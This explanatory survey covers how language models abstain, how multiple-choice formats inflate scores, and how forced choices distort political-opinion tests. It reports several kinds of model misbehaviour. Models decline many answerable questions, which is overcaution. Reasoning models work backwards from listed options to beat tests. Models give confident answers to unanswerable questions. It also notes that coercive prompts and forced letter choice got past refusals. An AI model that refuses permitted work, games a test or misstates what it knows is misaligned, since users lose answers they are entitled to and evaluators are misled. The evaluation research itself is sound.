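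Ling, Liu and colleagues ran that test in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026). They gave three models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem listed some facts and a conclusion, which the model had to label true or false. Half came from FLD, a synthetic set with proofs of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The facts settled every problem, so abstaining was always a mistake. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option.

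| Model and problem set | Right without "Unknown" | Right with "Unknown" | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

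When the models could decline to answer, their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and they declined 34.5% of the problems. On four-option questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, and no model declined more than 7.4% of any set.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the random word almost as often, at rates within 6.2 points of those for "Unknown". The researchers conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, whatever it is called. However, one model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth from the premises and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so it had apparently worked out what a third option besides true and false must mean. The models may therefore still have been uncertain when they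 chose the random word.

They could also tell most undecidable problems from decidable ones. On 600 further problems whose facts leave the conclusion open, they chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, so their false-answer rate was 14.9%, compared with a false-abstention rate of 34.5%.

The question type may matter so much because "Unknown" can mean two things in logic problems. Both problem sets use it as a label for conclusions that the facts don't settle, so a model can choose it either as the answer to the problem or to say that it doesn't know the answer. A model that fails to find a long proof may conclude that there is none. Consistent with this, the models declined more often when the proof had more steps. When asked why they had declined, they cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Many of these abstentions may be wrong answers to a question with three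 possible answers. On a medical question with four treatments, "Unknown" can hardly mean anything except that the model doesn't know.

### How much the models knew about the declined problems

When Ling and colleagues removed the option and asked the declined problems again, the models got 66.1% right. This sounds as if they knew most of the answers, but guessing between true and false is right half the time. Suppose a model knows a share k of the declined problems and guesses the rest. Then:

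0.661 = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k ≈ 0.32.

Out of 100 declined problems, the models would have known the answers to about 32 and guessed the other 68, getting 34 of those right by luck. Accuracy on declined problems varies greatly between models and problem sets. GPT-5.4-nano got only 52.5% of its declined FLD problems right, barely better than guessing. The highest result was 83.4%, which would mean that the model knew the answers to about two thirds of the problems it declined.

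Ling and colleagues give this calculation in an appendix and call 32% a strict lower bound on the abstentions that don't reflect a lack of knowledge. This bound depends on the assumption that a model either knows an answer for certain or guesses blindly. A model with a 66% chance of getting each problem right would produce the same result without being certain of any answer.

The other results also suggest that the models declined partly because of difficulty. Without the option to decline, they got 79.4% of all the problems right, so the declined ones were harder than average. With the option, about 91% of the answers they gave were right. For every 100 problems, the option removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones. That is a bad trade for a quiz, but it may be a good one where wrong answers do serious harm.

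Two further experiments do not settle the question. When the researchers repeated the declined problems three times, the models declined about two thirds of them every time. This rules out random variation, but the models could also have declined consistently because those problems were hard for them. The researchers also used a separate program to check the models' written reasoning on the declined problems. The reasoning pointed to the right conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%, a difference that chance could explain.

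### Evidence that abstention follows confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether abstention depends on how sure a model is or is only a reaction to the format. They first asked 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to decline. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option for declining. The confidence figures came from the first round, so the new option could not have affected them.

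GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second round, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%, although every question had a correct answer among the options. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it declined, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence also predicted when the other three models declined.

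GPT-4o was still not very good at choosing which questions to decline. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, and its confidence explained less than half of the variation in its abstentions. The prompt also encouraged caution, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, the numbers that pass between its layers. They computed the average difference in activity between 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it was less confident. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of these questions without any change, 7.0% at the strongest setting towards confidence, and 66.5% at the strongest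 setting away from it.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but the method partly builds in the result because the researchers had sorted the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline. The difference they added probably contained a preference for or against declining as well as confidence in the answer. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the most cautious and the most confident setting, so the extra abstentions removed right answers at nearly the same rate as wrong ones.

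These findings are compatible with those of Ling and colleagues if a model's confidence largely determines which questions it declines, while the prompt and the options determine how confident it must be to answer. A model with GPT-4o's cut-off of 77% would decline many problems that it had a 66% chance of getting right. Adding an option can therefore cause many needless abstentions even when the model's uncertainty is real.

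Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how the decision to answer or decline forms inside ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the model began its response, they compared its score for the most likely token that starts an answer with its score for the most likely token that starts a phrase such as "I don't know". The higher score predicted whether the model answered or declined in 97.6% of cases. On 27% of unanswerable questions, the answer token scored higher.

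The researchers traced this balance to a small share of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the lean towards an answer. Strengthening the components that promote answering cut false abstentions by 11 percentage points but raised false answers by 12. Strengthening those that promote abstaining had roughly the opposite effect, so neither change made the models better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

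A small separate program that read the activity of these components did better, cutting false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% and raising the share of correct decisions to answer or decline by 12.2 points. The models' internal activity evidently contained more information about whether a question was answerable than their responses reflected. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial services don't have.

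### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* tests 20 models on 20 datasets, which include over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. For example, one question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. The models answer in free text, with no listed option to decline. Another language model judges whether they abstained, and its judgments agreed with those of human graders 88% of the time.

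Training models to reason lowered their abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the models they were built from. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. Letting the two models reason for longer generally made them more accurate but no better at abstaining, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The two models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, but a prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

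When the models in *AbstentionBench* abstained, they were usually right to, whereas Ling and colleagues found many false abstentions. Much of the difference is probably due to the printed option to abstain, which makes declining as easy as answering. Without that option, a model has to depart from the expected answer and point out the problem unprompted.

Reasoning models can still fail to decline unanswerable problems when they have explicit permission. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a maths problem lacked information or had no solution. On the harder of two problem sets, the models declined between 16.9% and 54.2% of the unanswerable problems. In some of the failures, the model kept returning to the problem until it ran out of tokens and never gave an answer. When the researchers interrupted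 these cases and asked for an answer, the model could correctly decline in more than half.

They then built a system that monitors the model for internal signs that a problem is unanswerable and encourages it to abstain. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. Abstention also improved greatly for the four other models on the harder set, where they lost at most 2.5 points of accuracy.

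### Results on newer models

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 robot instructions paired with images. Higher reasoning effort still lowered abstention in at least one newer family, GPT-5.4, and model size had little effect. The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained only 39.0% of the time.

Newer models can also decline far too often. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 questions from research papers on the Arctic, each with four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. They tested eight models, all at high reasoning effort.

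| Model | False abstentions, right answer listed | False answers, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Fable and Astra. Astra abstained on 74.1% of questions without a right answer, but also on 63.0% of questions with one.

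Astra's caution was selective, however. The published scores imply that when the right answer was listed, about nine in ten of the answers Astra gave were right, compared with fewer than six in ten for Sol. Astra seems to have been good at declining questions it would have got wrong, but much worse at detecting that the list had no right answer. When the right answer was removed from questions it had previously got right, it usually chose a wrong option. Language models wrote and validated the questions, and no expert checked them, so some options marked wrong may be defensible.

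### What to vary before trusting an abstention rate

The wording of an instruction to abstain can change how often a model picks a wrong option. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from 1,118 maths questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". On questions it had consistently got right when the answer was listed, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 32.5% of the time when told to abstain if unsure, but 9.1% of the time when told to abstain if none of the choices was correct. A model that has worked out the answer isn't unsure, so the first instruction doesn't apply. Even with the second instruction, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had consistently got right, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. Kim and Jung did not offer "ABSTAIN" when the right answer was present, so they couldn't measure whether the second instruction also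 makes models abstain when they should answer, which it may.

Rewording an instruction to decline can affect a model's behavior as much as changing the instruction's meaning. Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstentions in Gemma 3 27B until the threshold reached 80%. With the threshold at 100%, 13 of 20 paraphrases made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions. A designer should try several phrasings and report the range of results.

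The **position** of the "Unknown" option mattered little in the one direct test. Ling and colleagues put it first, second or third, and the abstention rate changed by at most 4.1 percentage points. The test covered only three models on true/false questions, and shuffling the options is easy enough to do anyway. *Second Guess* (2026) describes a way to use the extra option without taking the model's choice of it at face value. A program asks each question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random position, and treats any change of answer as a sign of doubt.

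The **question type** can change the result completely, as the logic problems showed. Rewriting those problems with lettered options changed abstention by at most 6.3 points, so the layout was not the cause. A test set should include the question types the system will face in use, with answerable and unanswerable examples of each. Pairs that differ only in whether the right answer is available are best, because they show whether the model declines in response to the missing answer or tends to decline regardless.

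Models differ widely in how often they decline questions they could answer. Kumaran and colleagues analyzed four models, which declined between 27% and 82% of the same answerable questions. They excluded a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4%. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), where models answer from retrieved documents, false abstentions ranged from 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Ling and colleagues found that instruction tuning made small Gemma models much more likely to choose "Unknown" but made little difference at 26 billion parameters and above. Even models from one company can differ greatly, as GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Astra did on the Arctic questions, so a developer who switches models has to measure both errors again.

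## What multiple-choice scores include besides knowledge

If a multiple-choice test has no option to decline, a model has to guess when it doesn't know the answer, and some of its guesses are right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options each. If it picks at random on the other 40, it gets about 10 right and scores about 70%. If it can rule out two wrong options on each of those 40, it gets about 20 right and scores about 80%, although it still knows only 60 answers.

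### Correcting a score for guessing

Like the earlier estimate for the declined true/false problems, the classical correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. With k options per question, a model that knows a share K of the answers scores K + (1 − K)/k on average. Solving for K gives:

corrected score = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60 for the model that guesses among four options, which is the share it knows. It is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.73 for the model that rules out two options, which is 13 points too high. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives the same results. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses this correction, under the name Cohen's kappa, to compare subjects whose questions have different numbers of options.

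The correction can also lower a score too much. If the model firmly believes a false answer to each of the 40 questions, and that answer is among the options, it never guesses and scores exactly 60%. The correction then reduces its score to 47%.

A score also doesn't show how sure the model was. A model that always takes the most probable option will choose A whether it gives A a probability of 99% or gives A 30% and each other option less. If A is right, it earns one point in both cases. Kumaran and colleagues showed that these probabilities help predict which questions a model declines, so the chosen letter alone leaves out useful information.

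Asking models which options are wrong can reveal partial knowledge that ordinary multiple-choice scores miss. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes a test in which 31 models listed every option they thought was wrong. They earned credit for each wrong option they ruled out, but nothing if they ruled out the right answer. This changed the models' ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. Models with similar ordinary scores may differ in how much they know about the questions they get wrong, though some may just handle the unusual instruction better.

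### Answer pooling

Elimination credit is the part of a multiple-choice score that a model earns by ruling out weak options rather than recognising the answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues developed answer pooling to estimate it on benchmarks where several questions share a passage, image, video or topic. On QuALITY, which tests understanding of long articles, they took five questions about the same article and shuffled their 20 options into one list. The model had to match each question to one option, using no option twice.

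For example, two questions about an article on a shipwreck might ask who owned the ship and who rescued the crew. The wrong options written for the first question may be easy to dismiss. But the pool also includes the rescuer's name, which a model with only a vague grasp of the article may choose as the owner.

Pooling also makes lucky guesses much rarer. A model that guesses on five separate questions gets them all right with probability (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. When the options are pooled, that probability falls to 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about one in 1.9 million.

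The pool still contains each question's original options, so a model that can identify the right answer should pick it in either format, provided no other option fits. The researchers therefore treat any accuracy lost to pooling as elimination credit. They tested eighteen models on eight benchmarks, and pooling lowered every model's accuracy on every benchmark it was tested on. The table shows some of the QuALITY results.

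| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 0.24 |

The credit ranged from 0.03 for the strongest model to 0.24 for the weakest, so multiple choice made the models look more alike than they were. The gap between these two grew from 25 points to 46 when the options were pooled. Uneven credit can also change a ranking. Under multiple choice, gpt-oss-120b was 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B, but after pooling it was 2.1 points behind.

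A long list and an unfamiliar task could lower scores by themselves. To check this, the researchers kept the list at 20 options but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question about another article. Every text model then scored at least as well as it did on ordinary multiple choice, so the losses came from plausible wrong answers rather than the length of the list.

The elimination credit is only an estimate. It may be too high because a model with real but shaky knowledge is more likely to choose wrongly when there are more plausible options, and pooling counts that loss as elimination credit. Other models also flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions because a second option in the pool might be right. But pooling may also leave some elimination credit in the score, which would make the estimate too low. Between 82% and 97% of the models' choices came from the question's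 own four options, compared with 20% by chance, so the models could often tell which options belonged to which question.

### Removing answers from the pool

Deleting a right answer from the pool makes its question unanswerable, so the same test can measure how often models abstain. On QuALITY, Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five right answers in each group and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17%.

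Accuracy was a poor predictor of how often a model answered unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of the answerable questions right, but Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable ones and Flash-Lite answered 70%.

The researchers also asked the same questions separately, with "none of these" printed among the options. This lowered the false-answer rate of all eleven text models, to between 10% and 56%, but raised the false-abstention rate of ten of them, much as an "Unknown" option did for Ling and colleagues. Qwen3-32B's false-answer rate was 99% in the pool, 78% on separate questions with permission to answer "none", and 52% with the printed option. Its false-abstention rate rose from zero in the pool to 11% with the printed option.

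### Answering without the question

Models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open-weight models only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models beat a baseline that always picks the letter that is most often correct. Llama 2 70B got 58.5% right on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options. People had written HellaSwag's right answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped. Memorised test answers are an unlikely explanation, because the models did little or no better than the baseline when they saw the question with four blank options.

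Adding more options does not stop a model from finding the right answer without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it reached 41%, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of the additional wrong options, which may have made them easier to tell from the right ones.

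These scores measure how much information the options contain, but a model that can see the question may not use that information. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read newer models' written reasoning to see how they choose answers without seeing the question. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right from the options alone. Given the options of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. This was correct, though the hidden question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, this method no longer worked.

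Other answers took more knowledge. The models often tried to work out the missing question, and on the science test they recovered its meaning in 83% of the cases where the attempt led to a right answer, compared with 9% where it led to a wrong one. The researchers therefore argue that success without the question doesn't always mean the test is flawed. Inferring a question takes knowledge of the subject, but it is a different skill from answering the question without the options.

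Models can also answer many reading-test questions without seeing the passage. Before pooling the QuALITY questions, Eltahir and colleagues removed those that at least two of three models answered correctly from the question and options alone. This eliminated 49.7% of the questions, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had guessed at random.

### Free answers matched to a reference

The most direct way to measure what the options contribute to a score is to ask the questions without them. In answer matching, a model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model only needs to compare the two answers, not solve the problem.

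Chandak and colleagues compared ways of grading answers to competition maths problems, where software can check a free-form answer exactly. They measured each method's agreement with that check on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it compared answers with a reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger, scored 0.98 with the reference answer but 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice results for the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because the tested model chose the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options.

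On science and general-knowledge questions, the best answer-matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Removing the options changed the ranking of several models but did not raise costs, because models wrote shorter responses without options and checking a short answer costs little.

Many multiple-choice questions have no single right answer without their options. The researchers removed these questions, which made up more than half of the set. Removing them left proportionally more science and maths. The researchers did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague answers or several answers given at once.

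### How much scores fall without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least about 24 percentage points. Smaller models trailed larger ones from the same companies by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them.

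The classical correction for guessing lowers 82.3% to 76.4%, so blind guessing explains only about six of the 31 points. Some of the remaining loss comes from questions that make no sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, and a model can state many true facts about that tooth without giving the expected one. Because the researchers included these questions, the 31 points overstate how much the format inflates scores.

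Accuracy fell less in some other comparisons when the answer options were removed. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), accuracy on 850 pairs of news questions was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), removing the options lowered average accuracy on graduate science questions from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy from 91% to 77%.

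Calculation questions avoid vagueness, since a numerical answer either falls within a set margin of the right value or doesn't. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models choosing an answer with models writing a program to compute it. After a correction for guessing, scores were 12 to 39 points higher when models chose from options, even though any computed result within 20% of the right value counted as correct. The gap depended partly on the model and on whether the comparison included questions with faulty answer keys.

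Options can also mislead a model that knows the answer. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), which tests how well models understand long recordings, models were right only without options in 6% of cases, compared with 19% where they were right only with them. On one question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

### When the model sees the options

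Besides ruling out weak answers, reasoning models can work backwards from the listed options. For example, a model that can't solve the equation x³ − 4x = 15 can try each listed number until it finds that 3 works. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) studied this in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* by changing when 27 models saw the options on 15 benchmarks.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they answered in free text. Picking the option nearest to a slightly wrong answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

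The researchers also had models reason about the question before seeing the options, then choose a letter without further reasoning. In this format, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance. The method does not fully work for models that always reason before answering, because they can reason again after seeing the options.

These results seem to conflict with those from answer pooling, where the strongest models lost the least. But a pool still contains the right answer, so a model can test each option against the question. Eltahir and colleagues also turned thinking off where they could and otherwise set it to its lowest level, which left less room for such methods. A small loss under pooling therefore doesn't mean a model would do nearly as well in free text.

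### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Another test keeps the list of options but replaces the right one with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. The model has to reject every other option and cannot succeed just by recognising a familiar phrase. Sánchez Salido and colleagues did this with MMLU and with Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished questions. The smaller loss on the unpublished questions fits the researchers' view that models partly rely on memorised material, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

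The table shows some results on the English version of MMLU.

| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to medical exam questions. A clinician checked 100 of them and confirmed that "none of the other answers" was correct in 68. On those 68, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini, and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. The sample is small, but the drop was statistically significant even for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

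Both groups take the losses as evidence that models rely on familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That probably explains part of the losses, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% can't come from missing knowledge alone, because random guessing would score about 25%. The model must have avoided the new option or favored another. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer in ordinary tests, so models may have learned to avoid it. A model could therefore solve the problem, not find its answer listed and still pick a listed option, as Kim and Jung observed when they removed right answers.

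Another flaw in the design is that a model that always picked "none of the others" would score 100%. Raman and colleagues fixed this by making that option correct in only one question out of k, where k is the number of options. In the other questions, it replaced a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose it in 58% of the questions where it was correct and avoided it in 94% of those where it was wrong. Reporting both figures shows whether a model detects that the answer is missing or just tends to pick or avoid the option.

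### The case for multiple choice

Multiple choice has lasted mainly because grading it is exact and cheap. Its scores also stay comparable over time, whereas scores for free answers can become harder to compare when a provider updates the model that grades them.

Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. The rank correlation between multiple choice and answer pooling (1 means the same order) was 0.87 to 0.97 on text benchmarks, but only 0.65 to 0.82 on images and video. The six models tested on the news questions ranked in the same order with and without options. Multiple choice is therefore reasonably reliable for telling apart text models with clearly different scores, but a lead of a few points may reflect credit for eliminating wrong options.

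Pooling also lowered the scores of the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, by only about one point on MMLU-Pro and three on QuALITY, but by 7.5 on graduate science questions.

Forcing a model to choose can also reveal knowledge that it would not otherwise show. In the test by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 30% of questions correctly when it could decline. When it could not decline, it scored about 52% after correction for guessing, so it had been declining many questions it could have answered correctly. Safety testers face a similar problem when a model refuses to discuss a dangerous subject. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that when models had to pick a letter, they were about as accurate on questions they would otherwise refuse as on questions they would not.

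A model may also encode an answer that it cannot generate. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but did not generate it in 1,000 attempts. A free-text test would count this as missing knowledge, whereas the model might still pick the right answer from a list.

Free-text grading also distorts scores. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% on 200 multiple-choice questions. In free text, it scored 45.0% when only complete answers counted and 55.0% when partly right answers earned half credit. Its free-text answers were at least partly right on 37% of the questions it got wrong with options. The options helped the model on some questions and hid its partial knowledge on others.

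### Choosing a format

The choice depends on what the tester wants to learn from the score.

| Purpose | Format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how well a model will choose from a fixed list in service | Multiple choice with the same list | Include cases where no option fits |
| Compare many models cheaply | Multiple choice | Correct for guessing and report the score from the options alone |
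| Separate models that all score highly on an existing benchmark | Answer pooling | Check that no option fits two questions |
| Predict how well a model will answer users' open questions | Free answers matched to a reference | Use specific questions with one right answer |
| Find out what a cautious model knows | Forced choice | Report separately how often it answers when it can decline |

For example, a company that uses a model to sort support tickets into twelve categories should test it on those categories, since eliminating the unlikely ones is part of the job. If the company also wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions, a multiple-choice score will probably make the chatbot look better than it is, because customers don't supply answers to choose from.

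Pooling is not possible when each question stands alone, and answer matching is a poor fit for summaries or translations, which can be right in many ways. If only multiple choice is practical, a tester can also ask a sample of the questions in free text, as the 200-question comparison did. The sample shows roughly how much the options raise a model's score on that test, but the tester should repeat it for each model because the effect varies so much between models.

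## Forced verdicts where there may be no single right answer

Some questions have no single right answer. Whether the rich pay too much tax is a matter of opinion, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a message is rude. If respondents must choose one answer from a fixed list, they can't indicate that they are indifferent, find the question ambiguous or think several answers are acceptable. Forcing a choice on a knowledge test adds lucky guesses to the score, but on these questions it can create an opinion or an agreement that didn't exist before.

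### Political opinions on a four-point scale

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten used prompts designed to make the model pick an option every time.

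The researchers gave ten models the propositions and the four options without insisting on a choice. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option for 75.8% of the propositions. Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only one usable answer in total. Of 100 unusable answers the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides, but only six were refusals to answer.

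Later prompts added increasingly forceful instructions to choose an option. The strongest included a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die unless the model chose. GPT-3.5 now picked an option at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 still almost never did. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included threats.

The forced answers were also unstable. When the researchers reworded the opening question, such as by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but rewording moved each of them by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions.

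In a last experiment, the two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions on the four-point scale but mostly disagreed with them in these texts, and Mistral did the same with 23. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the comparison shows the effect of listing the options, not of letting the models stay neutral. No proposition shifted the other way, from disagreement on the scale to agreement in the texts. Whatever the subject, the list may have made the models more likely to agree, or the writing task may have made them more likely to disagree.

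Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting that matters, such as writing an article, and limiting claims to that setting. Other researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons and cites evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires, but limits its conclusions to positions on this test. This defence is reasonable for the direction of a model's lean, which the rewording did not change, but much weaker for its exact position.

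### Neutral options in newer tests

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined whether the values a model endorses in the abstract match its choices in concrete dilemmas. For the abstract questions, they asked which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority. They used 3,000 dilemmas that set 16 values against each other. They tested 24 models both with forced choices and with two further answers allowed, "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

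With these answers available, models gave a neutral response to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions. Many of these responses are sensible, since whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case. The researchers ranked the values without the neutral responses, because counting those as ties would have given many values the same rank. They then compared this ranking with the one from the dilemmas, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation.

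| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row suggests that forced answers to the abstract questions had mixed firm preferences with arbitrary picks. The fall in the third row occurred because many models gave so many neutral answers to the dilemmas that too few decisions remained for a reliable ranking. The same problem can affect the second row. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them decides only 12, but ranking 16 values takes at least 15 decisions.

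In tests of social bias, adding a neutral option made much less difference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes adding "Skip" to yes-or-no questions and "Prefer not to answer" to questions that compare two choices. Models used both options, but their measured preferences rarely shifted by more than 5 percentage points. When they chose an answer, they leaned much as they had under forced choice. How often a model declined also had little relation to how unequally it treated different groups, so a model that usually declines isn't necessarily fair.

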